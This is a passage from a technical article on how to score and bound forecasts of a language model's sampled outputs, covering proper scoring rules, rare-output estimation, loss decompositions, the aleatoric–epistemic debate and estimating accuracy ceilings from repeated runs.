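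Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, needed a rule that works for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They chose a loss based on the Itakura–Saito divergence. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p / q − ln(p / q) − 1

This loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so an estimate that is ten times too low receives the same loss whether the true probability is one in a hundred or one in a billion. It comes from a proper scoring rule, because if the loss for a single result y is y / q + ln q, its expected value is p / q + ln q, which is smallest at q = p.

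The three rules penalize the same errors very differently. The table shows the excess loss of several forecasts when the true probability is 0.001.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log loss (bits) | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000010 | infinite | undefined |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000008 | 0.0020 | 6.70 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000810 | 0.0097 | 1.40 |

The Brier score and log loss both penalise an estimate ten times too high more than one ten times too low. The Itakura–Saito loss does the opposite, which suits a safety team that would rather overestimate a dangerous behaviour than miss it.

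Wu and Hilton drew random prompts from eight distributions, such as strings of Spanish tokens or fragments of computer code, and always took the model's top-scoring next token. The randomness therefore came from the prompts instead of the sampler. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would score highest. They found the true frequencies by running three small models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for plain counting to find most of the target tokens even once.

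Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts that make the rare token more likely and then reweights the results to correct for it. Two others extrapolate from activations or scores on ordinary prompts. The better of these two splits each final activation into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if the parts were independent, which turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

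On the four-layer model, the average losses were 1.48 and 1.92 for importance sampling, and 2.16 and 2.48 for extrapolation. Giving every token the same estimate, chosen to minimize the loss, scored 2.62. An estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high would incur a loss of 1.48, so even the best method was imprecise. The methods often returned exactly zero, where the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton fitted a correction to each method's outputs, with a small added constant, before scoring them.

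Importance sampling requires finding prompts that produce the rare output, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular code is infeasible, but estimating the code's probability is easy if all codes are about equally likely. They see this as a reason to keep working on activation-based methods, even though those methods have had weaker results. Single tokens from small models also differ greatly from the behaviours that worry safety teams, which usually involve long outputs or sequences of actions.

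### Predictors that only give samples

Some predictors don't output a probability. A developer might ask a second language model whether the first will call the tool and get a sampled "yes" or "no", or might use trial runs of the first model as forecasts. These answers still come from a probability q, but the developer can't see it.

Scoring one sampled answer per run would again favor the overconfident predictor over one whose hidden probabilities match the model's, because the chance that the sampled answer is wrong equals the expected absolute error of the hidden probability.

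The developer can solve this problem by asking the predictor for two independent answers. With two possible outcomes, a predictor that gives probability q to the outcome that occurs has a Brier score of (1 − q)², which is also the chance that both answers are wrong. The developer can therefore record a loss of 1 when both answers are wrong and 0 otherwise. The average loss is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score, meaning that it is right on average however few runs there are. On the 100 prompts, both answers would be wrong in 8.8% of runs for a predictor with the true call rates and in 10.0% for the overconfident one. These rates equal the Brier scores the two predictors get when they state their probabilities.

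Shao and colleagues give the version for any number of outcomes. Written as a loss, with x₁ and x₂ for the two answers and y for the outcome, it is

1 + 1[x₁ = x₂] − 1[x₁ = y] − 1[x₂ = y]

where each bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The chance that the two answers agree is the sum of the squared stated probabilities, which is the only part of the Brier score that a single answer can't estimate. This version uses the sum over outcomes, so with two outcomes it gives twice the loss above.

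More answers per run make the estimate less noisy. If k of n answers are wrong on a yes-or-no outcome, the developer can average over all pairs of answers, which gives k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1)). Treating the share of "yes" answers as a stated probability and squaring its error is simpler but inflates the expected score by q(1 − q) / n. The answers have to be independent of one another and of the run, so a second answer given in the same conversation, where the model can see the first, doesn't qualify.

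Shao and colleagues needed the estimator because their language model generates several tokens at once and doesn't provide a list of probabilities. They tested it on conventional models, for which they could also compute log loss. Across models and stages of training, their combined Brier measure, for which higher is better, had a correlation of −0.966 with log loss. The two rules therefore ranked models almost identically when averaged over a large body of text. They may agree less on a predictor of rare outcomes, because a few forecasts of zero probability for outcomes that then occur can dominate the log loss and leave the Brier score almost unchanged.

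No such estimator exists for log loss, because the expected value of any quantity computed from a fixed number of yes-or-no answers is a polynomial in q, and a logarithm is not. If none of the answers matches the outcome, we also can't tell whether the hidden probability of that outcome was small or zero, and the log loss is infinite if it was zero.

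## Separating the predictor's ignorance from the sampler's randomness

A forecast of 50% can come from someone who knows that the model's odds are even, or from someone who has no idea what the model will do. Both forecasts get the same score, but only the second forecaster could do better by learning more about the model. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher's remark that not knowing the chances of events and knowing them to be equal are quite different states of knowledge.

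Language models add a third kind of uncertainty, the model's own uncertainty about the world. It is easy to confuse with the other two because all three can appear as a probability near 50%. The following cases distinguish them.

| Case | Sampler's randomness | Predictor's ignorance | Model's uncertainty about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for tomorrow's lottery numbers, a model always answers "I don't know", and the predictor knows this | none | none | high |
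| Asked for a synonym of "huge", a model picks one of two words with even odds, and the predictor knows the odds | high | none | none |
| At temperature 0, a model works through a long multiplication, and the predictor has no time to follow it | none | high | low, if the model is good at arithmetic |

In the lottery case, the model's uncertainty makes its output easier to forecast. In the synonym case, the model can use either word correctly, but no predictor without the seed can expect to be right more than half the time. The multiplication has only one possible outcome, ignoring rounding differences, but a predictor that uses little compute may still do no better than chance.

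Much of the research on uncertainty in language models is about the last column of the table. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) aim to distinguish questions with several valid answers from questions on which the model has seen too little training data. They measure the ambiguity of the question by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for a token. They measure the lack of training data by how strongly p reacts to small changes in the model's weights.

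At a temperature of 1, p(1 − p) is exactly the irreducible Brier score for a next-token forecast. It is only an estimate of ambiguity, since a model can also be evenly split because it doesn't know the answer. Grünefeld and colleagues used both measures together to predict whether answers were correct. The measures predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUC of 0.63 on questions where plausible answers conflict and close to chance on plain factual recall.

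### Calibration and lost information

The predictor's ignorance has two parts, which need different remedies. Separating them requires the concept of calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, among the runs for which it states a given probability, the outcome occurs in that share. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A predictor that forecasts 56% on each of the developer's 100 prompts is perfectly calibrated, because 56% of all runs have a call, but its forecasts don't distinguish between the prompts.

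Suppose a predictor gives the right forecast on the 60 settled prompts but cannot distinguish the 70% prompts from the 50% ones, and forecasts 0.8 for all 40 of them. Those prompts lead to 21 + 5 = 26 calls on average, or 65%, so the forecast is too high for the group. Lowering it to 0.65 would match the group average, but the forecast would still be wrong for each prompt because the two kinds have different probabilities.

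Let s be the stated probability, c the share of calls among all runs that receive the forecast s, and q the true call rate of the individual prompt. The two-term identity from the previous section, applied to all runs with the same forecast, gives an expected Brier score of

(s − c)² + c(1 − c)

The term c(1 − c) still mixes the sampler's randomness with the differences between prompts. Among the prompts that share a forecast, q averages c, and the average of q² is c² plus the average of (q − c)². Substituting both gives

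c(1 − c) = E[q(1 − q)] + E[(q − c)²]

where E is the average over those prompts. Averaging over all forecasts then gives the whole decomposition:

E[(s − y)²] = E[q(1 − q)] + E[(q − c)²] + E[(s − c)²]

The terms on the right are the sampler's randomness, the information lost by giving different prompts the same forecast, and miscalibration.

| Part of the loss | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
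| Randomness | 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.25 | 0.088 |
| Lost information | 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.65)² + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.65)² | 0.003 |
| Miscalibration | 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.65)² | 0.009 |
| Total | | 0.100 |

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that the same chain holds for every proper scoring rule, with the rule's own entropy and divergence in place of the squares. Under log loss, the example splits into 0.364 bits of randomness, 0.009 bits of lost information and 0.035 bits of miscalibration. Under zero-one loss, the lost information and miscalibration are both zero, because the predictor predicts the more likely outcome on every prompt that has one. Its accuracy is therefore at the 86% ceiling despite its ignorance.

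The idea is much older than the 2026 paper. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado trace it to Murphy's work on forecast scores, which Bröcker extended to all proper scores in 2009. In Murphy's version, the predictor's loss equals the loss from always forecasting the overall rate, minus what the predictor gains by separating the prompts (the "resolution"), plus the miscalibration. In the example, this is 0.246 − 0.155 + 0.009 = 0.100, the same total as before.

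### What would remove each part

Recalibration removes the miscalibration. The developer collects runs for which the predictor gave a forecast of 0.8, finds that 65% of them had a call, and replaces 0.8 with 0.65. The Brier score falls to 0.091. Recalibration can't lower it further, because a rule based only on the original forecast has to give all 40 prompts at 0.8 the same new forecast. The AUC stays at 0.926 because the replacement doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

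To remove the remaining 0.003 of avoidable loss, the predictor has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Better access may make this possible, for example if the predictor previously saw only a summary of each prompt and can now read the full text. More training examples can teach the predictor the difference only if its inputs differ between the 70% and the 50% prompts. If its inputs are identical for both, more examples only make the estimate of 65% more precise.

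Neither better access to the model's state nor more data reduces the 0.088. Two predictors with the same total loss can need quite different corrections. The overconfident predictor from the previous section, which assigns 0.9 on the 70% prompts and the correct probability elsewhere, also has a total loss of 0.100, but all 0.012 of its excess is miscalibration, so recalibration alone would reduce its loss to 0.088.

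Charpentier and Fernandes Machado ran simulations with known true probabilities, and the results matched what the formula implies. Recalibration brought the miscalibration close to zero but left the lost information almost unchanged, while a predictor with an additional input lost much less information. With limited real data, recalibration can make predictions worse, because the correction is itself an estimate and its errors can outweigh the gain. On a set of German credit records, it lowered the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55 but raised that of a random forest from 0.52 to 0.63.

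Combining calibrated predictors can also produce a miscalibrated forecast. In an example from the same paper, two predictors each give a forecast of either 25% or 75%, and all four combinations are equally common. The outcome never occurs when both forecasts are 25%, always occurs when both are 75%, and occurs half the time when they differ. Each predictor is calibrated by itself, but their average is miscalibrated because it gives 25% to an outcome that never occurs. Someone who keeps both forecasts instead of averaging them can determine the exact probability.

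### "Irreducible" depends on the information

The decomposition can have more than three parts. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add a further level of information and show that part of the supposedly irreducible loss then counts as lost information. They cite Kull and Flach (2015) for the point that what counts as irreducible depends on what the predictor can observe.

Each token of an answer adds such a level. In the earlier hypothetical prompt, the call probability is 0.55 at the start and moves to 0.9 or 0.2 after the first word. The irreducible Brier score is 0.2475 before that word and averages 0.125 after it. The drop of 0.1225 equals the average squared change in the call probability, 0.35², so a token reduces the score only if it changes that probability.

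If the additional information is the seed, the whole 0.088 counts as lost information. A developer who reports a loss as irreducible should therefore say what information the predictor was allowed to use. For a forecast made at the end of the prompt, without the seed, the natural reference is the model's full state at that point.

### Ignorance from lack of computation

A predictor can have that full state and still not know the outcome distribution, because computing it may require adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations. If the model's first token determines whether it calls the tool, one pass through the model gives the exact call rate. But if the model first writes even twenty tokens of reasoning, there are too many continuations to add up.

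Part of the sum is sometimes enough to find the best forecast. Suppose a developer has examined continuations with a total probability of 90%, of which 65 percentage points end in a call and 25 do not. The call rate must then lie between 65% and 75%. "Call" must therefore be the best point forecast, so the developer can reach the accuracy ceiling on this prompt without knowing the exact rate. This rarely works for long answers, because even the most likely texts have tiny probabilities.

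At temperature 0 there is only one continuation, but following it can still take too much computation. Suppose each prompt in a set asks a model to multiply two ten-digit numbers step by step and to call the tool if the middle digit of its result is even. About half the prompts lead to a call. A calculator wouldn't settle the forecast, because the outcome depends on the result the model writes down, which may be wrong. A predictor that runs a second copy of the model will be right, apart from rounding differences, but it needs as much computation as the run it is forecasting. A predictor that uses little computation may be unable to do better than forecasting 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

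The decomposition counts all of that 0.25 as lost information and none of it as randomness, even though the predictor had the prompt and the weights. The formula compares the forecasts only with q, the probability calculated from the full state with unlimited computing power, so it measures what the forecasts are missing, regardless of what the predictor could access. Two predictors that forecast 0.65 on all 40 unsettled prompts have the same 0.003 of lost information, even if one can't read the prompts and the other can read everything but has no time to calculate. To find out which problem a predictor has, the developer must vary its access and its computing budget separately.

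The accuracy ceiling rests on the same assumption. It is 100% for the multiplication prompts because conditional probability treats anything that follows from the available information as known. A well-designed predictor may therefore score far below the ceiling simply because it uses little compute.

### "Aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually distinguish "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from inherently random effects and is irreducible, from "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and is reducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), sets out this standard account. It gives the example of a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure about an estimate of 20%.

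When a predictor considers several outcome distributions possible, its total uncertainty is usually measured as the entropy of its overall forecast. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of those distributions. The epistemic part is the difference between the two, which equals the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown distribution.

Suppose one developer believes that a prompt's call rate is either 90% or 50%, with equal probability, and another knows that it is 70%. Both should forecast a 70% chance of a call on the next run. If that run produces a call, the first developer should raise the forecast for later runs to about 76%, while the second has no reason to change it.

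### Criticisms of the split

The size of each part depends on the scoring rule. For the unsure developer, replacing entropy with each rule's generalized entropy gives these figures.

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.040 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

Under zero-one loss, a forecaster gains nothing from learning the true rate, because "call" is a best forecast whether the rate is 90% or 50%. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) concludes that researchers should start with the decision they want to make and its loss, and derive a measure of uncertainty from them. It also argues that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have come to cover too many quantities. "Aleatoric", for instance, has meant the noise in the training data, the noise in the evaluation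 data, and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) similarly derives many of the rival measures from one formula by changing the loss and the modelling assumptions, and on this account the measures don't contradict each other.

Researchers disagree about how to define ignorance, even for a fixed forecast. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, that an outcome always occurs or that it never does. Someone facing the multiplication prompts is in the same position. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it means the number of possibilities left.

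Another disagreement is over how to treat lucky guesses. A predictor that says 70% on every unfamiliar prompt has no excess loss on prompts where the true rate happens to be 70%, even though it has no evidence for that rate. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by averaging the excess loss over all the rates that remain plausible given the data. This average suits a predictor that estimates its own reliability, but a developer who has measured the call rates can use the actual excess loss.

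The split also depends on the kind of model making the forecast. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, unlimited data won't remove the error. Kirchhof and colleagues report that some researchers count this error as aleatoric, since it is irreducible for straight lines, while others don't, since a curve would remove it. In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained several neural networks on artificial data with almost no noise in one region, where the true curve was hard to learn. The networks made similar mistakes there, so the usual method reported low epistemic uncertainty and attributed the errors to noise. The same can happen with predictors of model outputs. If ten probes all forecast 56% on all 100 prompts, their agreement suggests that randomness accounts for the whole Brier score of 0.246,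 when it accounts for only 0.088.

How much uncertainty is aleatoric also depends on what the predictor can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with the coin toss, as Simmons does. *JUCAL* (2026) notes more generally that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), reliability engineers had already recognised that a richer model can explain variation that a simpler one treats as noise.

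*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty can conflict with the standard definition, which is uncertainty that more training data would reduce. In the proof, a hidden fair coin has landed on 0 or 1. In one region, every label is a new coin toss independent of the hidden coin, and in another, every label equals the hidden coin. All the training data comes from the first region, and the predictor has to forecast a label in the second. Its uncertainty is one bit, and the standard measure counts all of it as epistemic. But no amount of further training data reduces it, so it doesn't meet the standard definition. A single observation from the second region would remove it completely.

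Young concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on how data is collected as well as on the uncertainty itself. Similarly, a developer who logs only ordinary prompts to a language model may learn nothing about how it responds to an unusual trigger phrase, however long the log becomes, when a few runs with the phrase could be enough to find out. If the phrase appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts, the developer needs to log on the order of 10,000 prompts to learn much about the response.

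### Replies to the criticisms

One defence of the definition is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, even if more of the same data wouldn't help. Young accepts that this makes the definition agree with the measure. But practitioners can then no longer use epistemic uncertainty to decide what to do, because methods that collect more samples for uncertain cases assume that more of the same data will help.

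Alamri and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sale and co-authors that defends the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and attributes its problems to the current mathematical frameworks. The terms remain in use. For example, *probly* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain even if the true distribution were known.

The defenders seem right that the distinction makes sense once the loss, the information and the data collection method are fixed. The critics have the stronger case against estimating the two parts from a predictor's own output and treating the result as a fact about the world. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of many estimation methods in which the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two contained almost the same information.

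### Why a sampler is an unusually clean case

Most of these difficulties arise because nobody knows the true outcome distribution. A further test might always explain what looks like chance in a medical scan, but a sampled language model's randomness comes from the draws, so measuring the model further cannot remove it.

The developer can also choose which prompts to run, which makes Young's hidden region accessible. A known program generates the reference distribution, so the choice between straight lines and curves as the kind of model matters only for the predictor. *JUCAL* states the general principle that someone who knows the exact distribution for an input has no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several outcomes are possible. Such knowledge is usually an idealization, but it is actually available for the 50/50 token.

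Ignorance and randomness are harder to separate when factors other than the sampler affect the outcome. Server load can shift the probabilities, and a second model that labels the outputs may add its own randomness. A customer of a commercial service may not know the exact model version or the hidden instructions that precede the prompt. The resulting uncertainty comes from ignorance, even if changes to either look random from outside.

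Conversations and agent tasks add uncertainty about how the user will reply. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that an unclear request looks like irreducible uncertainty until the model asks a clarifying question. What the model does next then depends on the user's answer. For example, a support agent that asks for an order number may look up the order if the customer has one and escalate the case if not. The customer's reply doesn't come from the sampler, and its probability can't be calculated from the model's weights. The developer can calculate a ceiling for each possible reply, but a ceiling for the whole conversation also requires an estimate of how customers behave, with all the usual problems of estimating from data.

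## Estimating a ceiling from repeated runs

With a real model, the developer would have to estimate the call rates by resampling, or running each prompt several times with fresh draws. For example, seven calls in ten runs give an estimated call rate of 70%. A ceiling calculated from these estimates is biased, even though the estimates themselves are right on average.

### Why few runs make a model look too predictable

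The obvious way to estimate the ceiling is to average the share of the most common outcome over the prompts, but this gives too high an estimate on average when there are few runs. On a prompt with a 50% call rate, ten runs split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise one outcome is ahead by luck, so the most common outcome has an average share of 62%, although the ceiling is 50%. On prompts with a 70% call rate, the average is 71.2%, which is closer to the ceiling because the less likely outcome rarely comes out ahead. For all 100 prompts, ten runs each give an average estimate of 87.6%, compared with a true ceiling of 86%. With one run per prompt, the estimate is 100% for any model.

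Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, study the same problem for images that several people have labelled. They build on *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022), which estimates the Bayes error by averaging the probability of the less likely class. That average is unbiased if the probabilities are exact. If they are shares of n labels, Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimated error is never too high on average, and that for an item with probability p it is too low by at most the smaller of

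p(1 − p) / (|2p − 1| n) and √(π / 2n)

Well away from 50%, the bias is therefore inversely proportional to the number of runs, n. At 50%, it is roughly 0.4/√n, so even with a hundred runs of an evenly split prompt, the estimated ceiling is about four points too high on average.

Entropy estimates err in the same direction, because luck makes the observed shares look more uneven than the true probabilities. If the developer puts the observed shares into the entropy formula, ten runs of a 50% prompt give 0.923 bits on average instead of 1. The standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds

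(M − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

where M is the number of different outcomes observed. With two outcomes and ten runs, it adds 0.072 bits. The average estimate for the whole set rises from 0.333 to 0.361 bits, close to the true 0.364. Prompts that gave the same outcome every time get no correction, which is right for the 60 settled prompts but not for a 70% prompt that happened to produce ten calls.

### Choosing on some runs and scoring on others

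The estimate is biased upward because the developer uses the same runs to pick the most common outcome and to measure its share. The developer can avoid this by picking the outcome from five of the ten runs and counting how often it occurs in the other five. The result is the accuracy of a predictor on new runs, so on average it can't exceed the ceiling. It is a little too low, because the most common outcome in five runs isn't always the most common overall. It averages 84.0% on the 100 prompts.

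A better use of the data is to pick the most common output from nine runs, score it against the tenth, and repeat until each run has been held out once. The table shows this method's average result next to the simple share, with ties broken at random.

| Runs per prompt | Share of the commonest outcome | Pick on all runs but one, score on that one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 89.3% | 83.4% |
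| 10 | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| 30 | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| 100 | 86.4% | 86.0% |

The true ceiling lies between the two columns. The lower estimate improves faster because a wrong pick on an evenly split prompt doesn't reduce expected accuracy. More prompts would make both estimates steadier but wouldn't bring them closer together.

No formula removes the bias completely, because the ceiling, like log loss, isn't a polynomial in the call rate. The larger of p and 1 − p has a kink at 50%, which no polynomial has.

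A developer can also pool information across prompts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) does this to predict whether at least one of several attempts at a maths question will succeed. It uses a beta-binomial model, which assumes that success probabilities vary between questions according to a flexible curve from 0 to 1. The model brought predictions closer to the observed success rates for up to ten attempts. A developer could fit such a curve to the counts from all prompts and calculate a ceiling from it, but with few runs the ceiling would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

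An estimator can be tested without knowing the true ceiling. Ushio and colleagues use the FeeBee framework, which adds known amounts of noise to the labels and checks whether the estimate changes as it should. If the developer flips each recorded outcome with a probability of 10%, a ceiling of 86% should fall to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.86 = 78.8%, so an estimate that hardly changes is unreliable.

### Agreement between pairs of runs

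The irreducible Brier score has no such difficulty. Two runs of a prompt with call rate p differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the rate of disagreement is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p). With k calls in n runs, averaging over all pairs gives

k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

In the example, two runs of the same prompt disagree 17.6% of the time, and the irreducible score is half of that, 0.088. Two runs per prompt are enough for an unbiased estimate. With ten runs, multiplying the observed shares k/n and 1 − k/n instead would make the score 10% too low.

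Pairs of runs agree 82.4% of the time. A predictor that imitates the model has the same accuracy, which is below the 86% ceiling. A developer who reports the agreement rate as the ceiling sets it too low, and a good predictor will appear to beat it.

Agreement does confine the ceiling to a range. Let a be the average agreement rate, c the ceiling and M the number of possible outcomes. Then

a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √((M − 1)(Ma − 1))) / M

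The probability that two runs agree is the sum of the squared outcome probabilities. This sum can't exceed the largest probability, which gives the lower limit. For a given largest probability, the sum is smallest when the other outcomes are equally likely, which gives the upper limit. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved an equivalent result in 1967 for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data, that case is practically identical to the new one, so copying its label is like using a second run as the forecast.

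With two possible outcomes, an agreement rate of 82.4% puts the ceiling between 82.4% and 90.2%. With any number of outcomes, the ceiling is at most the square root of the agreement rate, which here is 90.8%.

The range is narrower for a single prompt. If the agreement rate between two runs, a, is at least 50%, the ceiling is at least (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. An agreement rate of 58% puts the ceiling between 70% and 76.2%, however many outcomes there are. Averaging over prompts widens the range, as it does with entropy.

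### Studies of answer consistency

Researchers often report how consistently a model answers rather than a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open-weight models each question in MMLU-Redux, a four-option general knowledge test, ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers matched.

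| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

The larger models were much more consistent, though the study included only three of them. Most runs stopped after three tokens, so the chosen letter came before any reasoning. The results may differ for answers that follow long reasoning.

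Consistency is separate from correctness. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the average accuracy of the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%, while the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 79% to 50%. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct answered 98% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 1.0, including 29% that it consistently got wrong. A forecaster can predict those wrong answers as easily as the right ones.

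Pinhanez and colleagues call nine matching answers out of ten "0.99-consistency", but the test is weaker than the name suggests. A question whose most likely answer has an 80% probability passes 38% of the time. On the developer's set, about 65 of the 100 prompts would pass on average, although only 60 are settled.

The pass rate is also a poor guide to the ceiling, because with four options, the most common answer to a question that fails the test can account for anywhere from three to eight of the ten runs. For the 8-billion-parameter instruct model at a temperature of 1.0, the average share of the most common answer could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Publishing the answer counts from each question's ten runs would let readers calculate this share.

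Some runs produce no answer because they reach a token limit. Jiang and colleagues show three runs of Qwen3-8B on one maths problem. One gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens, one gave 353 after 3,032, and one had not finished when it reached the limit of 4,096. A forecaster should treat "unfinished" as an outcome. Suppose 60% of runs are right, 20% wrong and 20% unfinished. The ceiling is 60%, but discarding the unfinished runs would raise the estimate to 75%. That estimate would apply only to runs that finish, which the forecaster can't identify in advance.

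### Noise in resampled labels

Many studies train or test a predictor on observed shares. Kortukov and colleagues, for instance, use ten runs per prompt. These shares are noisy labels, so even a predictor that outputs the true probability has some error when scored against them. With ten runs, its mean absolute error is 0.123 on prompts with a 50% call rate, 0.07 on prompts with a 90% call rate, and 0.046 over the developer's whole set.

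The noise is easy to remove from a squared error. If s is the stated probability and the runs are independent of the forecast, then

E[(s − k/n)²] = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The last term is the variance of the observed share. An unbiased estimate of it is

k(n − k) / (n²(n − 1))

The developer averages this estimate over the prompts and subtracts it from the measured error. In the example, ten-run labels have an average noise of 0.0088. The predictor that outputs 0.9 on the 70% prompts has a measured squared error of 0.0208, and subtracting the noise leaves its excess loss of 0.012. The correction can produce a negative number on a single prompt, so it is useful only as an average. The correction also fails if the predictor learned from the same runs, because the predictor may have fitted their noise.

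Absolute error has no equally simple correction, because the effect of the noise depends on how far the forecast is from the true rate.

More runs per label also raise the best possible explained variance. On the 100 prompts, a perfect predictor explains 64% of the variance in single outcomes but about 95% of the variance in shares computed from ten runs. Two studies with equally good predictors can report very different figures just because they used different numbers of runs.

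### Scores above the ceiling

A predictor that scores above an estimated ceiling may simply be lucky. If it always names the likelier outcome on the 100 prompts, it gets 86 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(30 × 0.21 + 10 × 0.25) = √8.8 ≈ 3

In about 12% of single passes, it gets 90 or more right.

The score and the ceiling may also refer to different targets. Suppose a researcher labels each prompt with the majority outcome of ten runs and tests the predictor against that label. A majority is easier to forecast than a single run, so a perfect predictor would score 92.0% on average, with ties broken at random. Comparing that score with the 86% ceiling for single runs would make the predictor appear to exceed the maximum possible accuracy.

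Labels can also come from the wrong distribution. Ushio and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The original labels were assigned before the images were shrunk, but about 50 people later labelled each shrunken image for a companion dataset. These later labellers were less certain, so their answers implied a Bayes error higher than the error a classifier had achieved on the original labels.

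Their remedy, isotonic calibration, assumes that the shifted probabilities still rank the items correctly. It takes one label per item from the right distribution and fits new probabilities that never decrease along the old ranking. A developer could use it after a model update, with the old call rates and one new run per prompt, if the update preserved the order of the rates. The guarantee improves slowly, roughly with the cube root of the number of items. Calibration alone isn't enough to estimate the ceiling, because the constant forecast of 56% is calibrated but would imply a ceiling of 56%.

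Leakage is another possible cause. If the predictor trained on the same runs used to test it, it can memorize their outcomes. Ushio and colleagues note that a classifier scoring above its limit may have trained on the test set.

### How many prompts and runs a claim needs

A single pass over the 100 prompts measures a predictor's accuracy to within about 5.8 points at 95% confidence. A score of 86% is therefore weak evidence that a predictor has reached the ceiling, because a predictor with an expected accuracy of 81% could easily score the same. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 3,400 runs, or 34 per prompt. The developer still has to estimate the ceiling as well.

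Measuring the gap between the predictor and the best forecast directly takes fewer runs. The developer runs each prompt 30 times and records the most common outcome as a reference forecast. In the example, the reference is on average only 0.1 points below the ceiling. The developer then makes fresh runs of only the prompts on which the predictor and the reference disagree, because on the others both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on five of the 100 prompts, 100 fresh runs divided among those five measure the gap to within one point. The whole test takes about 3,100 runs.

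That result covers only those 100 prompts. To generalize to a wider population, the developer also needs enough randomly chosen prompts. Suppose a predictor picks the less likely outcome on 5% of prompts and loses 40 points of accuracy on each, as it would with a 70/30 split. The developer would then need about 300 prompts to estimate the average gap to within one point, even if they knew each prompt's call rate exactly. At 30 runs per prompt, that is 9,000 runs. Estimating accuracy to the same precision from one run per prompt would take about 4,600 prompts and would not provide an estimate of the ceiling.

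### The 93% limit on predicting human movement

A well-known estimate from another field shows how a published limit can fail. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) used three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users to estimate how accurately anyone could forecast which phone tower a person would be near in the next hour. The records included a phone's location only when someone used it, so about 70% of a typical user's hours had no location. Song and colleagues dropped the 5,000 users with the largest gaps and corrected the other users' entropy estimates for the missing hours.

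The typical user had an entropy of about 0.8 bits per hour, which gives a maximum accuracy of about 93% under Fano's inequality. The paper calls this maximum "the fundamental limit for each individual's predictability". Always predicting the person's most visited place for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) still describes the 93% figure as a theoretical benchmark for later research.

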